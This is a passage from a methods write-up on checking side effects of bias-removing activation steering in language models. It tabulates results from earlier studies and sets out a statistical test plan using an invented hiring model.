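### Side effects in the earlier experiments

The table lists side effects from seven of the experiments discussed so far. A blank means the study does not seem to have measured the effect, not that there was none.

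| Experiment | Output level | Sensitivity to legitimate variables | Other biases | Ability or text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks: removing race and gender | Acceptance changed by −6.8 to +13.5 points | | | MMLU fell by 0.10 to 3.71 points |
| Nguyen and Tan: averaging out race in Gemma | Acceptance changed by −37 to +21 points | | | |
| Cyberey and colleagues: auditing with injected gender | | Share of variation explained changed by up to 0.01 in credit; grades fell by 0.05 in one admissions model | | |
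| Sauter and Schirmer: context vectors | Rule-breaking in plain prompts rose by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit of strength | | | Test scores fell by 1 to 3 points on average, and by 12 in one case |
| Dong and colleagues: distilled readiness to act | Intended | Slope for the evidence changed by −0.17 to +0.08 | Stronger preference for "yes" | Balanced accuracy on other tests of acting changed by −10 to +6 points |
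| Zhou: fear vector | Intended | d′ for unsafe buildings fell by 0.49 | | |
| Ma: gender vector | | No significant change in 284 of 320 settings, by a strict test | | 61.5% passed the arithmetic check, compared with 57.1% unsteered |

The most important blank is in the first row. Karvonen and Marks closed the race and gender gaps, but we don't know whether the edited models gave experience and skills the same weight as before. A first check is to compare which résumés each model accepted before and after the edit. If the edit changed only the effects of race and gender, the résumés within each group should stay in almost the same order.

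### A test plan

The plan below orders the checks and applies them to an invented hiring model. The model recommends an interview when an applicant's score plus a random error is above zero. An experimenter steers it to remove a gender gap. Unknown to the experimenter, the steering makes the random error five times as large and leaves every score unchanged.

**1. Crossing the variable with a legitimate variable and steering strength.** The experimenter tests every combination of gender, experience and steering strength, collecting 400 independent answers for each. The table shows the true interview rates, with a successful edit for comparison.

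| | Men, little experience | Women, little experience | Men, long experience | Women, long experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.5% | 9.7% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Steered | 36.7% | 39.7% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| Successful edit | 6.7% | 6.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Averaged over experience, steering cuts the gender gap from 9.6 percentage points to 3.1. If the sample matches these rates exactly, the 95% interval for the remaining gap is −1.7 to 7.9 points. The gap is no longer statistically significant, so someone who looked only at gender might conclude that steering had removed the bias.

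**2. Report the mean, the gap and the legitimate slope.** The regression now needs terms for experience, q:

log odds = β0 + β1x + γ1q + α(β2 + β3x + γ2q)

Here q is −½ for little experience and +½ for long experience, and γ2 is the change in sensitivity to experience per unit of strength. A successful edit changes only the sensitivity to gender, so β2 and γ2 should be zero. With real data, the experimenter should also check whether the gender gap differs between levels of experience, because opposite gaps could cancel out.

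| | Interview rate | Mean log odds | Gender gap in log odds | Effect of experience in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.9% | −0.92 | 0.75 | 3.46 |
| Steered | 46.1% | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Successful edit | 37.9% | −0.91 | 0 | 3.44 |

Steering reduced the gender gap by 83% and the effect of experience by 81%, so gender still counts for almost as much relative to experience (a ratio of 0.20, down from 0.22). The interview rate rose by eight points because larger random errors move every rate towards 50%.

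If the extra error is in the log odds, reading the log odds from the token scores would reveal it more directly. Errors that average zero would not change the mean gap within pairs and would only make the gap vary more from pair to pair.

**3. Comparison with random directions of equal length.** With 19 random vectors, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the gender vector reduces the gap more than all of them do. If random vectors of equal length do very little, the experimenter can also lengthen them until they reduce the effect of experience as much as the gender vector does. In the example, random vectors that reduce it by adding noise would narrow the gender gap about as much as the gender vector does, so the gender vector has no special effect on gender.

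**4. The experimenter should choose the layer and strength on one set of résumés and report results on another.** Suppose the experimenter tries 60 combinations of layer and strength, all with a true gap of 3.1 points. If the samples are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one combination will show a gap within 0.3 points of zero. A test on new résumés would show that this result was luck. All versions of a résumé should be in the same set, and the second set should resemble the prompts the system will receive. The rule for choosing a setting should also cover side effects, for example by excluding settings that change the effect of experience by more than 10%.

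Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using the same English prompts they later used to report its results. They acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic.

**5. Equivalence testing.** A non-significant gap may not be zero, so the experimenter can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the experimenter sets a margin, such as 2 percentage points either way. The gap passes at the 5% level if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −0.9 to 7.2 points, so the experimenter cannot claim that steering closed the gap.

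Changes in the output level and in the effect of experience need the same test. A 10% margin allows the effect of experience to change by at most 0.35, but it fell by 2.82.

Equivalence tests need large samples. Even for the successful edit, where the true gap is zero, the test needs about 3,000 independent answers for each combination of gender and experience to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points. Pairing reduces that number.
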